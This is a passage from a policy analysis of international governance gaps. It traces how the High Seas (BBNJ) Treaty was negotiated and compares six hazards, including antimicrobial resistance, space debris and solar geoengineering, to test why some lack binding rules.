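Data on country reporting give the partnership's defenders some support. In 2025, 104 countries reported to the WHO's surveillance system, and 157 have contributed to WOAH's database on animals. The two systems collect different information, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that veterinary officials will share information with an organisation they know and might share less with a health agency that replaced WOAH. Specialist advice also matters, because hospitals and fish farms need quite different measures.

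On balance, it seems better to keep the four agencies and hold someone accountable for their combined result. ReAct proposes that the ministerial conferences, held about every two years, review each country's progress against the 2024 commitments and supplement self-assessment with more objective checks. Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID think the evidence panel could also help track progress. Neither the conferences nor the panel could compel a government to act, but a regular public account of total drug use, pollution and funding would make it harder for each agency to report only on its own part.

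Ministers are due to meet in Abuja from 6 to 8 December 2026, after a long delay. Fletcher reports that the draft "Abuja Compact" calls for them to include resistance in routine budgets and send more data to the WHO, the FAO and WOAH. Each agency already has a database for this, but monitoring of drug residues and resistant microbes in the environment is still limited.

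## Marine life beyond national waters: two decades from gap to treaty

Governments have tried to deal with antimicrobial resistance by coordinating four agencies without changing their powers. Responsibility for the high seas was also split among several bodies, but governments went on to negotiate a binding treaty, the BBNJ Agreement (for "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction"). Journalists usually call it the High Seas Treaty. The UN set up a working group in 2004, governments adopted the text in 2023, and the treaty took effect in January 2026.

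### One body for each industry

A coastal state can regulate fishing and most other economic uses of the sea up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from its shore. Farther out are the high seas and, beneath them, the deep seabed beyond every country's continental shelf. These areas beyond national jurisdiction make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Tuna, sharks, whales and seabirds migrate through them, and cold-water corals grow on their underwater mountains. One pass of a bottom trawl can destroy corals that took centuries to grow.

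UNCLOS, the law of the sea convention, requires its members to protect the marine environment both within and beyond their own waters. But it never mentions biodiversity by name and largely leaves each government to decide what the duty means for its own ships. It also guarantees the freedom to sail, fish and do research on the high seas.

States created separate bodies for particular activities. Regional fisheries organisations set catch limits and can close areas to fishing, but each covers only certain waters or species and binds only its members. The IMO can ban discharges from ships or route them around a sensitive area. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the deep seabed. It has set aside areas where it allows no mining, but trawlers may still fish there. The London treaties deal with dumping. The CBD protects species and habitats inside national borders, but beyond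 them it applies only to activities its members control. Experts under the CBD have described more than 300 ecologically significant areas of sea, but the label gives an area no legal protection.

Governments in two regions got further. In 2010 the members of OSPAR, a treaty on the north-east Atlantic, declared six protected areas on the high seas. OSPAR gave its members no power over fishing, so protection from trawlers depended on a separate fisheries commission, which had closed much of the same seabed to bottom fishing in 2009. In the Antarctic, a single commission manages both conservation and fishing, and in 2016 it agreed to protect 1.55 million square kilometres of the Ross Sea. But it decides by consensus, and Russia and China then spent years blocking proposals for more protected areas. According to an explainer from the London School of Economics, less than 1 per cent of the high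 seas is under full or high protection, and the Ross Sea accounts for much of that.

Even if all these bodies had done their jobs well, four things would still have been missing. One was a way to create a protected area anywhere on the high seas that bound all industries and all regions. Klerk (2023) explains that such an area usually manages the activities in a place together and gives conservation more weight than other closures do. The existing bodies could each close an area to one activity, but according to Galvin's *High Seas, Low Regulation*, no single mechanism could protect it from every threat.

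No institution could make governments follow a common procedure for assessing environmental impacts either. UNCLOS requires its members to assess activities that may do serious harm, but only "as far as practicable", and just a few industries, such as seabed mining, had detailed rules. No institution could require companies or governments to share the benefits of genetic material from the high seas, and none was responsible for helping poorer countries obtain the ships, laboratories and training needed to take part in any of this.

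### Common heritage or free to take

The longest argument was over genetic material. Enzymes from microbes around hot seabed vents, for example, are useful in industry and research because they work at temperatures that destroy most other enzymes. Robert Blasiak and colleagues found in 2018 that one German chemical company, BASF, had registered 47 per cent of the marine gene sequences named in patents, and that organisations in ten countries accounted for 98 per cent. The sequences came from national waters as well as the high seas, but developing countries could still see who was likely to profit if access stayed free.

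Under UNCLOS, the resources of the deep seabed are the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim them, and the International Seabed Authority is supposed to share the proceeds of mining. Developing countries argued that the same principle should apply to living things, so that anyone who made money from a deep-sea organism would owe something to everyone else. The United States, Japan and other countries with strong research industries answered that collecting samples was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. They worried that fees and permits would discourage science.

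The wording of UNCLOS favoured the richer countries, because it defines the resources of the seabed as minerals. But the definition is weak evidence that the drafters meant to exclude the organisms that live around hot vents. Scientists discovered these communities only in 1977, by chance on a geological expedition, when the negotiations were already under way. The treaty also applies different rules to the seabed and the water above it, which makes little sense for an organism that drifts between the two.

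Few commercial products are known to come from the high seas, so neither side knew how much money was at stake, which probably made the dispute harder to settle. Developing countries did not want to give up a share of what might become a large industry, and richer countries did not want to promise a percentage of unknown future sales.

### From a working group to a treaty

The General Assembly set up its informal working group in November 2004. IISD's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) records that the group met three times between 2006 and 2010 to exchange views. Progress was slow because governments disagreed about whether they needed new law. The European Union wanted a new agreement, mainly to create protected areas. The United States, Russia, Japan and Iceland were among the states that thought governments should make better use of existing bodies instead. Several of these states also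 had large fishing industries and were comfortable with the existing fisheries bodies.

The working group broke this deadlock in June 2011 by recommending a package of four subjects: genetic resources and the sharing of benefits, protected areas and similar tools, environmental impact assessments, and help with skills and technology for developing countries. A later United Nations document restates the rule that negotiators had to address the subjects "together and as a whole".

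The package made a deal possible because the two main groups that wanted a treaty had different priorities. The EU cared most about protected areas and assessments, while many developing countries cared most about genetic resources and technology. If governments had negotiated protected areas alone, developing countries would have gained little from agreeing and had nothing left to bargain with once the treaty existed. With the package, each group had to accept the other's priorities to get its own. But an agreement on protected areas, which might have been ready years earlier, had to wait for one on genetic resources.

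Even then, the 2011 recommendation left open whether to negotiate a treaty or make better use of existing agreements. At the 2012 Rio conference, world leaders promised to decide by 2015. After long debates about scope and feasibility, the working group reached consensus, and on 19 June 2015 the General Assembly decided to develop a binding treaty. To win over the doubters, it added that the treaty should not undermine existing bodies.

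A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017 to recommend what the treaty should contain. It could not agree, so it forwarded one list of points on which most delegations converged and another of points on which they differed, noting that neither reflected consensus. The General Assembly called a negotiating conference anyway. Under its rules, delegates had to seek consensus but could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if they failed. This meant that no single government could block agreement indefinitely, the way Iran and Russia have been able to in the talks on the Biological Weapons Convention.

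The conference first met in September 2018 and was supposed to finish by the middle of 2020. It did not start working on a draft treaty until its third session, in August 2019. The Covid-19 pandemic then stopped in-person meetings for two years. Delegates exchanged views online, but nobody expected them to make their hardest concessions that way. When they met again in March 2022, only two people from each delegation could be in the room.

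A session in August 2022 ended without agreement on how to share money from genetic resources, what should trigger an impact assessment, or how the treaty's members would make decisions. The conference resumed in February 2023. After a final round of closed consultations lasting more than 36 hours, its president, Rena Lee of Singapore, presented a text. Carbon Brief's *What does the ‘High Seas Treaty’ mean for climate change and biodiversity* reports that the talks finished at 9.53 pm on 4 March. Lawyers and translators then checked the wording in six languages, and the conference adopted the treaty on 19 June 2023, eight years to the day after the decision to negotiate it. It did so without a vote, although Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

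The treaty needed 60 ratifications. National parliaments took time to approve it, and IISD counted only 21 parties on 31 March 2025. Many governments then hurried to ratify around a UN ocean conference in Nice that June, where ministers could announce it. Morocco provided the sixtieth ratification on 19 September, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026. The fixed target helped the treaty's supporters. Supporters of the 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation lack that advantage, because its threshold rises as more states join the London Protocol.

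### What governments agreed to

The treaty's guiding principles include both the common heritage of humankind and the freedom of marine research, so the negotiators avoided choosing between them on genetic resources. No state may claim sovereignty over the material. Researchers must give notice through their government of what they plan to collect and where, at least six months in advance if possible. Each batch receives an identifier so that others can trace its later use, and scientists must share samples and data on the treaty's terms. The United Nations has already posted notices of at least two planned collections.

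Money was harder to agree on. Developed members must pay into a special fund every year, whether or not anyone makes a profit, so poorer countries get some money from the start. Each payment is initially half of the member's contribution to the treaty's ordinary budget. Developed members have not yet agreed to a royalty, but the COP will decide later whether to replace these payments with something else, such as a share of sales. If it can't reach consensus, a three-quarters majority is enough, though a member may delay the new payment rules for itself by up to four years.

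The treaty covers genetic sequence data, but LSE notes that governments still disagree about how far the duty to share benefits should apply to it. Once a laboratory has sequenced an organism and put the result in a public database, a company may be able to use the sequence without handling the sample.

The rules on impact assessment are more detailed than those in UNCLOS. A government must first screen a planned activity if it may have more than a minor or transitory effect, or if its effects are poorly understood. It must carry out a full assessment, with public consultation, if there are reasonable grounds to think the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. Some delegations wanted an international body to make the final decision, but each government kept the right to authorise activities under its jurisdiction or control. Other members can register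 concerns and the treaty's Scientific and Technical Body can make recommendations, but neither can stop an activity.

It is not always clear which government that is. The Environmental Law Institute's *Charting New Waters* (2026) gives the example of a multinational consortium that repairs an undersea cable with a remotely operated vehicle. A fishing boat falls under the country whose flag it flies, but several countries might have some claim to control the repair, or might each deny that they do.

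### The promise not to undermine other bodies

Under Article 5, members must interpret and apply the treaty in a way that "does not undermine" other relevant agreements and bodies. The General Assembly made this promise in 2015 and repeated it in its 2017 instructions to the negotiators. The treaty does not define "undermine", and the word has at least two possible readings.

"Undermine" can be read in two ways. If it refers to authority, the COP would undermine a fisheries organisation by setting its own catch limits in an area where that organisation is responsible for catches. If it refers to effectiveness, the COP may add stricter measures, provided that they do not weaken what the organisation has done. An older agreement on fish stocks that cross boundaries uses the word mostly in the second sense, about ships that make conservation measures less effective.

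For protected areas, the treaty mostly follows the first reading. Article 22 lets the COP establish an area and adopt measures compatible with those of other bodies, whose competences it must respect. Where a measure falls within another body's competence, the COP may only recommend it to that body and to the treaty's own members. Members have a duty to promote the treaty's aims when they take part in decisions elsewhere, so a government that votes for a protected area in New York ought not to oppose it at the next fisheries meeting. But the duty is soft, because members need only "endeavour" to do so "as appropriate".

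The treaty's rules on fishing differ from one part to another, which summaries often miss. The rules on genetic resources exempt fishing and, with some exceptions, fish known to have been caught beyond national waters. The rules on protected areas contain no such exemption, but leave most decisions about fishing to the regional organisations. Impact assessments can in principle cover fishing too, though a government need not carry one out if another body already requires an equivalent one.

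Member states can propose protected areas, alone or together. Each proposal must describe the area's boundaries, wildlife and existing human activities, and the measures its sponsors want. The secretariat publishes the proposal, the Scientific and Technical Body reviews it, and governments, other international bodies, scientists and indigenous peoples can comment. The sponsors then revise the proposal, and the自Scientific and Technical Body makes a recommendation to the COP.

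The COP tries to decide by consensus. If it fails, two-thirds of the members voting must first agree that they have exhausted every effort, and three-quarters must then approve the area. If 100 members voted, 26 could block it. The threshold is higher than the usual two-thirds for matters of substance, but the rule is still much better than the Antarctic commission's consensus rule, which lets a single member block a decision.

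The decision binds all members after 120 days, except those that object before then. A member can object only if the decision is inconsistent with the treaty or with the member's rights under UNCLOS, if it discriminates unjustifiably against that member, or if the member cannot practicably comply. The member must then explain its reasons, adopt measures of equivalent effect as far as practicable, and renew the objection every three years. These rules are much stricter than a simple right to refuse, but the objecting government is the first to judge whether its reasons qualify.

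When a natural event or human activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, the COP can adopt temporary emergency measures more quickly. Even then, it may act only if no existing body can deal with the harm in time.

### A protected area on the Nazca ridge

The Salas y Gómez and Nazca ridges, off Chile and Peru, are among the early candidates for protection. They form a chain of seamounts about 2,900 kilometres long, mostly outside national waters, and many of the species there live nowhere else. A Chilean official has been working with conservationists on a proposal, according to the Environmental Law Institute. GOBI's *Historic milestone for ocean protection* describes a German-led project in which Chile and five other countries are preparing such proposals.

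Other bodies already manage these waters. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation sets catch limits for jack mackerel, regulates the squid fishery and restricts bottom trawling. A separate commission manages tuna fishing. Suppose Chile proposes an area with no fishing, no mining and strict limits on sampling, and the proposal passes every scientific review and gets its three-quarters majority.

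The protected area would then exist in law, with a published boundary and a management plan. Members would have to apply any limits on collecting genetic samples, because no older body regulates that collecting. The ban on mining would go to the International Seabed Authority as a recommendation, and any request to move shipping lanes would go to the IMO. The ban on fishing would go to the two fisheries organisations, which could accept it, weaken it or do nothing.

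Chile, China, Australia and the EU would all have a vote at the South Pacific fisheries organisation and, as parties to the BBNJ Agreement, a duty to promote its aims there. The United States and Russia belong to the fisheries organisation but not to the agreement, so they could help decide whether fishing stopped without having had a vote on the protected area. If consensus failed, the organisation could decide by vote, again with a three-quarters majority, and members could object under its own procedure. A closure would bind every member that did not object, including those outside the agreement.

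Without that second decision, a squid boat could keep fishing inside the protected area without breaking any rule of the fisheries organisation. A government could still ban its own boats, but it would risk leaving the squid to its competitors. Enforcement would also depend mainly on the countries where the vessels are registered, though satellites now make it much easier to see which boats are there.

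Some supporters of the treaty are careful not to weaken the older bodies. When Chile, the likely sponsor of one of the first protected areas, joined, it declared that the treaty must in no way undermine the South Pacific fisheries organisation, the International Seabed Authority or the IMO, among others (declaration reproduced in the legal database i-law). The treaty allows no reservations, so Chile cannot change its obligations this way, but it has made clear that it doesn't want the COP to take over fisheries management.

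### Members and absentees

The treaty had 83 parties on the day it took effect, according to IISD's *BBNJ agreement enters into force*. The total reached 100 in September 2026, when six countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, ratified during the General Assembly's meetings, according to *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) by the High Seas Alliance, a coalition that campaigned for the treaty. Nigeria followed on 24 November (allAfrica's *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN* (2026)).

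The most important absentees are the United States, which has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Russia, which objects that it is unbalanced. The United States has never joined UNCLOS either. States outside UNCLOS may still legally join the new treaty, according to the United Nations, and Turkey has done so. The obstacle for the United States is mainly political, since its Senate has left UNCLOS unratified for decades.

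The absence of the United States and Russia may matter less for fishing than it seems, because China, Japan, Spain and Indonesia, which have some of the largest fleets on the high seas, have all joined. It matters more for seabed mining. In 2026 an American subsidiary of a Canadian company applied under US law for rights to about 65,000 square kilometres of international seabed between Hawaii and Mexico, without going through the International Seabed Authority. *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents the application as an attack on the common heritage of mankind. China has its own interests in seabed minerals, but the application does raise a legal problem, because a COP decision to protect part of that seabed would not bind the United States.

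### What the first conference has to settle

The first COP will meet at UN headquarters in New York from 11 to 22 January 2027. It has to choose Brussels, Valparaíso in Chile or Xiamen in China to host the secretariat. China entered last, in January 2026, according to UN Today. The main group of developing countries wants the secretariat in a developing country, which would rule out Brussels but leave its members to choose between Chile and China.

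A preparatory commission was supposed to settle the rules of procedure beforehand, but it left several unsettled at its last session, in March and April 2026. Palau, speaking for small island states, complained that many of the disputes had "nothing to do with the Ocean". Governments argued, for instance, about how to count the EU's votes, what to call indigenous peoples and local communities, and how large a majority should be needed to change the rules later. They made more progress on money and agreed on a 35-member committee to design the special fund.

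The most serious open question concerns Article 18, which keeps national waters and territorial disputes out of decisions on protected areas. Under the draft rules, any state could notify the secretariat that a proposal raises such a concern. The COP could then discuss a proposal that falls under the article but not decide on it. Several delegations feared that an earlier version would let one state veto an area just by claiming a dispute. The Philippines insisted that the rule creates no veto, but IISD lists Brazil, Chile, India and Saudi Arabia among the other countries that reserved their positions. If a claim were enough to stop a proposal, one state could block a protected area despite the three-quarters voting rule.

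The first COP is unlikely to create any protected areas, because the scientific body that must review proposals doesn't exist yet. Governments also have to decide which countries count as "developed" and therefore pay into the special fund, and how protected areas will be managed.

### How much of the gap remains

Many supporters think the treaty ends the era of ungoverned high seas. Mzee Ali Haji, who led Tanzania's negotiating team, told UN News that "there is now control of the activity in the high seas" (United Nations, 2026). This is fair for some activities. Members now have to give notice before they collect genetic material and assess the likely effects of new projects in any industry. Where no older body exists, the COP can directly regulate an activity inside a protected area. Before 2026, no such duties or powers covered the whole high seas.

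Fishing and shipping are the main industries on the high seas, and mining may be the next. The bodies that regulated all three in 2025 still do. A sceptic can therefore argue that the treaty created a body to protect marine life but gave it no authority over most of what harms that life. James Michel, a former president of Seychelles, makes the milder point in allAfrica's *The BBNJ Agreement* (2026) that a treaty on paper will not restore marine life without money, institutions and political courage. But more money for the COP would not give it the power to close a fishery that another body manages.

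Whether that matters depends on how the older bodies respond, and past experience is mixed. In the north-east Atlantic, OSPAR and the fisheries commission protected much of the same seabed, although neither could give the other orders. It helped that their members were mostly the same European governments. In the Antarctic, years of scientific work and broad support did not overcome opposition from two states with fishing interests. The new treaty might make such opposition more embarrassing, since a government would have to explain why it was ignoring a recommendation that three-quarters of the COP had endorsed. But embarrassment is not a very reliable means of enforcement, particularly against Russia, which has rejected the treaty from the start.

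The clause preserved a large part of the gap, but it also helped make it possible to close the rest. The states that doubted the need for a treaty agreed to negotiate in 2015 on the understanding that the older bodies would keep their powers. Without that promise there would probably have been a weaker process or none, and the same organisations would still have been responsible for fishing.

The COP could probably do most in places that no fisheries body covers. Just outside Argentina's waters in the south-west Atlantic, hundreds of foreign boats catch squid every year, and no regional organisation manages the fishery. The COP would have no other body to defer to there, and could arguably set catch limits itself within a protected area. But Argentina and the United Kingdom both claim the nearby Falkland Islands, so a proposal could easily raise a problem under Article 18. Argentina is also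 among the countries that have not accepted the draft rule on applying that article.

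## What the cases share and where they differ

Of the six hazards, only harm to marine life on the high seas has a binding treaty of its own in force. Ocean fertilisation has a binding text that still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, and the other four have nothing beyond soft law. Danger alone doesn't explain the difference, since drug-resistant infections kill over a million people a year and ocean fertilisation has killed nobody.

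### The six cases side by side

| Hazard | Gap named | First soft law | First binding text | In force | Form of missing ownership | Main objectors | Triggering event | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research | 2005 | 2024 | None | – | Rules on weapons and outbreaks, none on peaceful experiments | Governments protecting sovereignty and defence work; many virologists | Ferret experiments, 2011; possibly Covid-19 | Small |
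| Ocean fertilisation | 2007 | 2008 | 2013 | Not yet | A willing owner with an uncertain mandate | None in 2008, though some governments defended research | Planktos's plan, 2007 | Small at first, now growing |
| Solar geoengineering | 2010 | 2010 | None | – | Many bodies for the effects, none for the activity | United States, Saudi Arabia; in 2024 also states that wanted stricter limits | None before 2010; balloon launches, 2022 | Small but growing |
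| Space debris | 1993 | 2007 | None | – | A state for each satellite, nobody for the total | Spacefaring powers | Chinese missile test, 2007; collision, 2009 | Very large |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 1998 | 1998 | None | – | Four agencies, each with a part | Farming interests and meat exporters | None | Large |
| High-seas marine life | 2003 | 2006 | 2023 | 2026 | One body for each industry | United States, Russia, Japan, Iceland | None | Large in fishing, uncertain in genetics |

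A gap counts as named in the first year that an intergovernmental body, its official advisers or a standing group of government agencies took up the hazard. Soft law counts only if governments themselves adopted it, which excludes the WHO's 2010 guidance on dual-use research and the space agencies' 2002 debris guidelines. A binding text has to be an international treaty or amendment that governments wrote for the hazard, so the general duty on laboratory accidents in the Pandemic Agreement doesn't qualify. The last date is the year the binding text took effect.

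Some of the dates are debatable. The World Health Assembly's 2024 resolution covers laboratory risk in general. If it counts as soft law on pathogen research, the Assembly's 2005 resolution could count too. No text deals specifically with enhancement experiments, so a stricter standard would leave the entry without a date. For antimicrobial resistance, the Assembly urged governments to act in 1998, but the first global plan came 17 years later. The 2006 entry for marine life is a UN General Assembly resolution on bottom trawling, which is only one of the threats.

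### How the delays depend on the starting point

Counted from the year the gap was named, soft law took a year or less for ocean fertilisation, solar geoengineering and antimicrobial resistance. It took three years for marine life, 14 for debris and 19 for pathogen research. A binding text took six years for ocean fertilisation and almost 20 for marine life. The other four hazards still have no binding text, after waits ranging from 16 years for solar geoengineering to 33 for debris.

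Governments look much slower if the delay is measured from earlier warnings. Kessler and Cour-Palais warned about space debris in 1978, and the UN guidelines came 29 years later. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria, 70 years before the first global action plan.

Counting from a later date makes the delay look shorter. The United Nations traces the high seas treaty to a General Assembly resolution of December 2003, and the wait for a text from that date was nineteen and a half years. The wait was eight years from the decision to negotiate, in June 2015, and less than five from the first negotiating session. A defender and a critic of the UN could therefore give very different figures and both be right.

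Counting from the decision to negotiate has a serious flaw, however. Ocean fertilisation would show a delay of three years, from the members' call for a control system in 2010 to the amendment, but the four hazards that lack a specific binding text would show no delay at all, because governments never decided to negotiate one. Counting from the date a gap was named is less precise, but it includes the delay in those four cases.

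### Cases that ended differently

All six hazards are in the table because they lacked an owner, so it is hard to tell from them alone why some hazards lack one. They also aren't a random sample of dangerous hazards. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists about the 302 hazards in a UN catalogue and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Antimicrobial resistance is the only one of the six among those ten, though the list also includes deadly pandemics, which an enhanced pathogen could cause.

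Research on treaties has had the opposite bias. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) complained in *International Nonregimes* that scholars had studied almost nothing but successes and so had no control group. For example, scholars often credit networks of experts with bringing about environmental treaties, but such networks were just as active on coral reefs, for which governments made no treaty. They define a "nonregime" as an issue on which governments could gain from a multilateral agreement but have none. They distinguish cases where nobody has seriously tried to reach an agreement, where talks are stuck, and where governments tried and gave up.

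Governments have not seriously attempted a binding agreement on debris or antimicrobial resistance. They considered including a specific duty on pathogen research in the Pandemic Agreement but dropped it. Solar geoengineering may not qualify as a nonregime, because Dimitrov and colleagues look for established policies in at least three countries before they expect an international one.

These labels can change quickly. Marine life would have counted as stuck in 2010. Small arms were one of the six nonregimes in the 2007 article, but in 2013 governments adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers them. The long waits in the table are therefore weak evidence that a hazard will never get a treaty.

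Asteroid impacts are a useful contrast because governments organised a reasonable defence without a treaty. COPUOS, the UN committee on outer space, set up a team of experts in 2001. In 2013 it recommended a warning network for observatories to share data and a planning group for space agencies to prepare missions to deflect an asteroid. Rhodes and Kemp think the technical side works well, though it depends heavily on a few contributors such as NASA. The UN's space office became the planning group's permanent secretariat partly to protect the group if a major partner left.

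In *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape point out that an asteroid with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth triggers a coordinated international response. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025, and observatories worldwide tracked it until they could rule out an impact with Earth in 2032. They consider the collapse of a major Atlantic current far more likely than an impact, but note that no comparable arrangement exists for it.

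COPUOS also wrote the debris guidelines, under the same consensus rule, but it does not have debris under control. The main difference is that one capable space agency could deflect an asteroid for everyone, without anyone having to give up a profitable activity, whereas a few careless operators can spoil an orbit for all the others. Even for asteroids, governments have not settled who would decide on a deflection that might move the point of impact from one country to another.

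Stopping ozone depletion did require companies to give up something profitable. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. UNEP brought governments together to plan research in 1977. Governments adopted the first binding text, the Vienna Convention, in 1985. They adopted binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the protocol took effect in 1989. Counting from 1977, as the table does, the first binding text took eight years and binding limits took ten. That is slower than people tend to remember, but far quicker than the high seas treaty.

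Several things made ozone depletion easier to address. Fairly few companies produced CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so its producers had reason to want limits on their foreign competitors too. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. None of the six cases combines all these advantages.

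### Testing five explanations

There are five common explanations for why a hazard like these goes without binding rules:

- no international body had the mandate;
- powerful states disagreed;
- the harm was slow and its victims were scattered;
- no shock forced governments to act;
- the activity was profitable.

Every one of them fits several of the cases, so the most useful evidence comes from cases that fit one explanation but not another.

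The lack of a mandate fits the cases of pathogen research and solar geoengineering well. It can't be the full explanation, because four agencies have mandates on antimicrobial resistance and there is still no limit on drug use in farming. Ocean fertilisation is a better test, because the members of the London treaties were willing to take it on. They adopted non-binding rules within 15 months, but 13 years after they wrote a binding version, it is still not in force. Having an owner seems to have sped up the first response but done little to bring binding rules into force.

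Disagreement among powerful states explains the deadlock over solar geoengineering in Nairobi and much of the first decade of talks on marine life. But no government campaigned against the 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation, and most members still haven't ratified it. Dimitrov and colleagues found no lobby against protecting coral reefs either, and the United States, Japan, France and Australia all gave leadership and money, yet governments preferred an informal partnership to a treaty. The high seas treaty took effect without the United States or Russia. Agreement among the great powers is therefore not enough to produce a treaty, and it isn't always necessary.

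These cases don't support the plausible idea that governments neglect slow harm with scattered victims. Ozone depletion causes skin cancers decades later in people who will never know the reason, yet it led to one of the most successful environmental treaties. An escaped pandemic virus could kill quickly and in every country, but no binding international rule covers laboratory research on such viruses. Evidence that harm crosses borders may matter more than how quickly the harm occurs. Dimitrov and colleagues think coral reefs and forests have no treaty because scientists could document the local damage but had little reliable evidence of harm to other countries. A lack of such evidence doesn't explain the debris case, though, since everyone accepts that a fragment can hit anybody's satellite.

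In these cases, shocks did not always lead to international rules, and governments sometimes acted without one. Covid-19 was as large a shock as governments are likely to get, and it produced new national rules on pathogen research but no specific international duty. It is an imperfect test because nobody has established whether a laboratory was involved. The cause of the 2009 satellite collision was undisputed, but that didn't lead to a treaty either. Governments agreed the high seas treaty without a disaster, and a single company's plan was enough to make them act on ocean fertilisation.

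Governments were already negotiating over ozone when scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole. The announcement came two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, and scientists had still not confirmed the hole's cause when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. The hole probably added urgency to the negotiations. Likewise, delegates in Vienna were already discussing the asteroid warning network the week in February 2013 when an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. A shock seems to help most when governments already have a proposal in front of them and agree on what caused the damage.

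Profit is a poor predictor of whether governments will reach an agreement. Pathogen research and, until recently, solar geoengineering involved little money and got no binding rules, while CFCs were a large industry and got them. Profit better predicts what an agreement leaves out. Governments removed a proposed 30 per cent cut in antimicrobial use on farms from the 2024 declaration, and the high seas treaty leaves fishing largely to the existing fisheries bodies. The ban on profiting from ocean fertilisation experiments also came under pressure only once more companies hoped to sell carbon credits.

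Disagreement among the states whose consent is needed therefore explains more of the failed negotiations than any other cause, but it doesn't explain why governments leave uncontroversial texts unratified. Several causes usually occur together, so six cases and two contrasts are too few to separate them properly.

### Is a missing mandate only a symptom?

A sceptic can go further and argue that a missing mandate is hardly a cause. Governments write the mandates, and they have extended them when they wanted to. They applied two treaties on dumping to ocean fertilisation, used an ozone treaty to limit refrigerants that barely affect ozone, and let the WHO inspect the two smallpox laboratories. They have not extended the World Health Assembly's power over disease regulations to laboratories. On this view, governments leave a hazard without an owner because they can't agree on what an owner should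 do.

The sceptic's best evidence comes from forests. After years of failed talks on a forest treaty, governments created a UN Forum on Forests and explicitly denied it the power to make policy. Dimitrov and colleagues, one of whom attended the sessions, report that both sides helped to make it powerless. Opponents of a treaty, such as the United States and Brazil, wanted to keep control of their own forests. Supporters, including Canada and France, thought that a useless forum would make the need for a treaty more obvious. The disagreement continued after the forum was created.

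Still, disputes about the right forum have by themselves delayed action for years. The evidence panel on antimicrobial resistance still did not exist in November 2026, seven years after it was first proposed, and the arguments over its design have mostly been about who would run it. On marine life, governments debated from 2004 to 2015 whether they needed new law or could rely on existing bodies. The sceptic can fairly reply that states with large fishing fleets liked the existing bodies because those bodies suited them. The forum dispute therefore accounts for at most eleven years of delay, and probably a good deal less.

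The London treaties offer a cleaner comparison. The same governments, in the same meetings, have made more progress on three new techniques used in the sea than on cloud brightening, which may fall outside the treaties' mandate. The comparison is still imperfect, because some of these governments may also have an interest in cloud brightening, which Australia has tested.

*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) explains why overlapping institutions make delay easy. No institution in such a regime complex ranks above the others, so a government that dislikes a decision in one body can take the matter to another (forum shopping). Some goals fall under no institution's mandate, and institutions can blame one another when nothing improves. A government can also block action without defending the hazard by saying that the subject belongs elsewhere, as the United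 States and Saudi Arabia did when they wanted to leave solar geoengineering to the IPCC.

Scholars disagree about who gains from this. Daniel Drezner argues that it favours powerful states, which can afford lawyers and delegates for every meeting and can threaten to leave any forum they dislike. Others think that overlapping bodies also give experts, officials and campaign groups more ways around an obstacle. The cases here mostly support Drezner, but Mexico, which had no say over what American companies did in the United States, was able to use a CBD decision to justify banning their balloon launches.

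Alter and Raustiala expect governments will only rarely create a single new body with authority over the whole problem, because some prefer the flexibility of the existing arrangement and any new institution will overlap with older ones. Overlap was a problem for the high seas treaty despite its promise not to undermine other bodies. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023), Russia complained at the adoption that the text did not settle how existing organisations would avoid becoming subordinate. It did not demand a vote, out of respect for the developing countries that wanted the treaty.

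The sceptic is probably right that a mandate cannot produce binding rules that governments don't want. But when governments are willing or indifferent, it matters a good deal whether an institution already has the authority and a regular meeting where it can use it.

### What governments keep trying

Supporters of action often ask for an expert panel first, since it commits nobody to a rule. This worked for ozone and asteroids, where experts did years of preparatory work before governments decided anything. It failed twice for solar geoengineering because many governments thought the panel itself would change the politics. A panel is most useful when governments mainly disagree about facts, because governments that disagree about whether an activity should exist at all will fight over the panel instead.

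Extending an existing treaty on a related subject is the quickest route. The members of the London treaties and those of the CBD both produced soft law this way, without creating a new institution. But the new rules inherit the old treaty's membership and limits, and some hazards have no suitable treaty to extend. The BWC, for example, covers a subject related to peaceful pathogen research but is otherwise a poor fit.

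When international talks are slow, national regulators can make voluntary standards a condition of licences, grants or market access. Such conditions influence foreign satellite operators, laboratories and meat exporters only as far as they need the regulator's market or money, and cannot limit a worldwide total.

Negotiators also trade several issues in a package, as they did for the high seas treaty and are trying to do in the BWC talks. A package is safer when negotiators can outvote a lone objector, which was possible in the high seas talks but is not in the BWC talks.

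Finally, governments sometimes narrow a problem until they can agree on it. Dimitrov and colleagues describe how UN talks on small arms moved from the whole trade to illicit sales, which hardly any government wanted to defend. The resulting 2001 programme left out legal sales, although some legally sold guns later reach the black market. The UN resolution against anti-satellite missile tests is similarly narrow, since it doesn't restrict the weapons themselves.

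## Which international bodies hold parts of frontier AI risk in 2026

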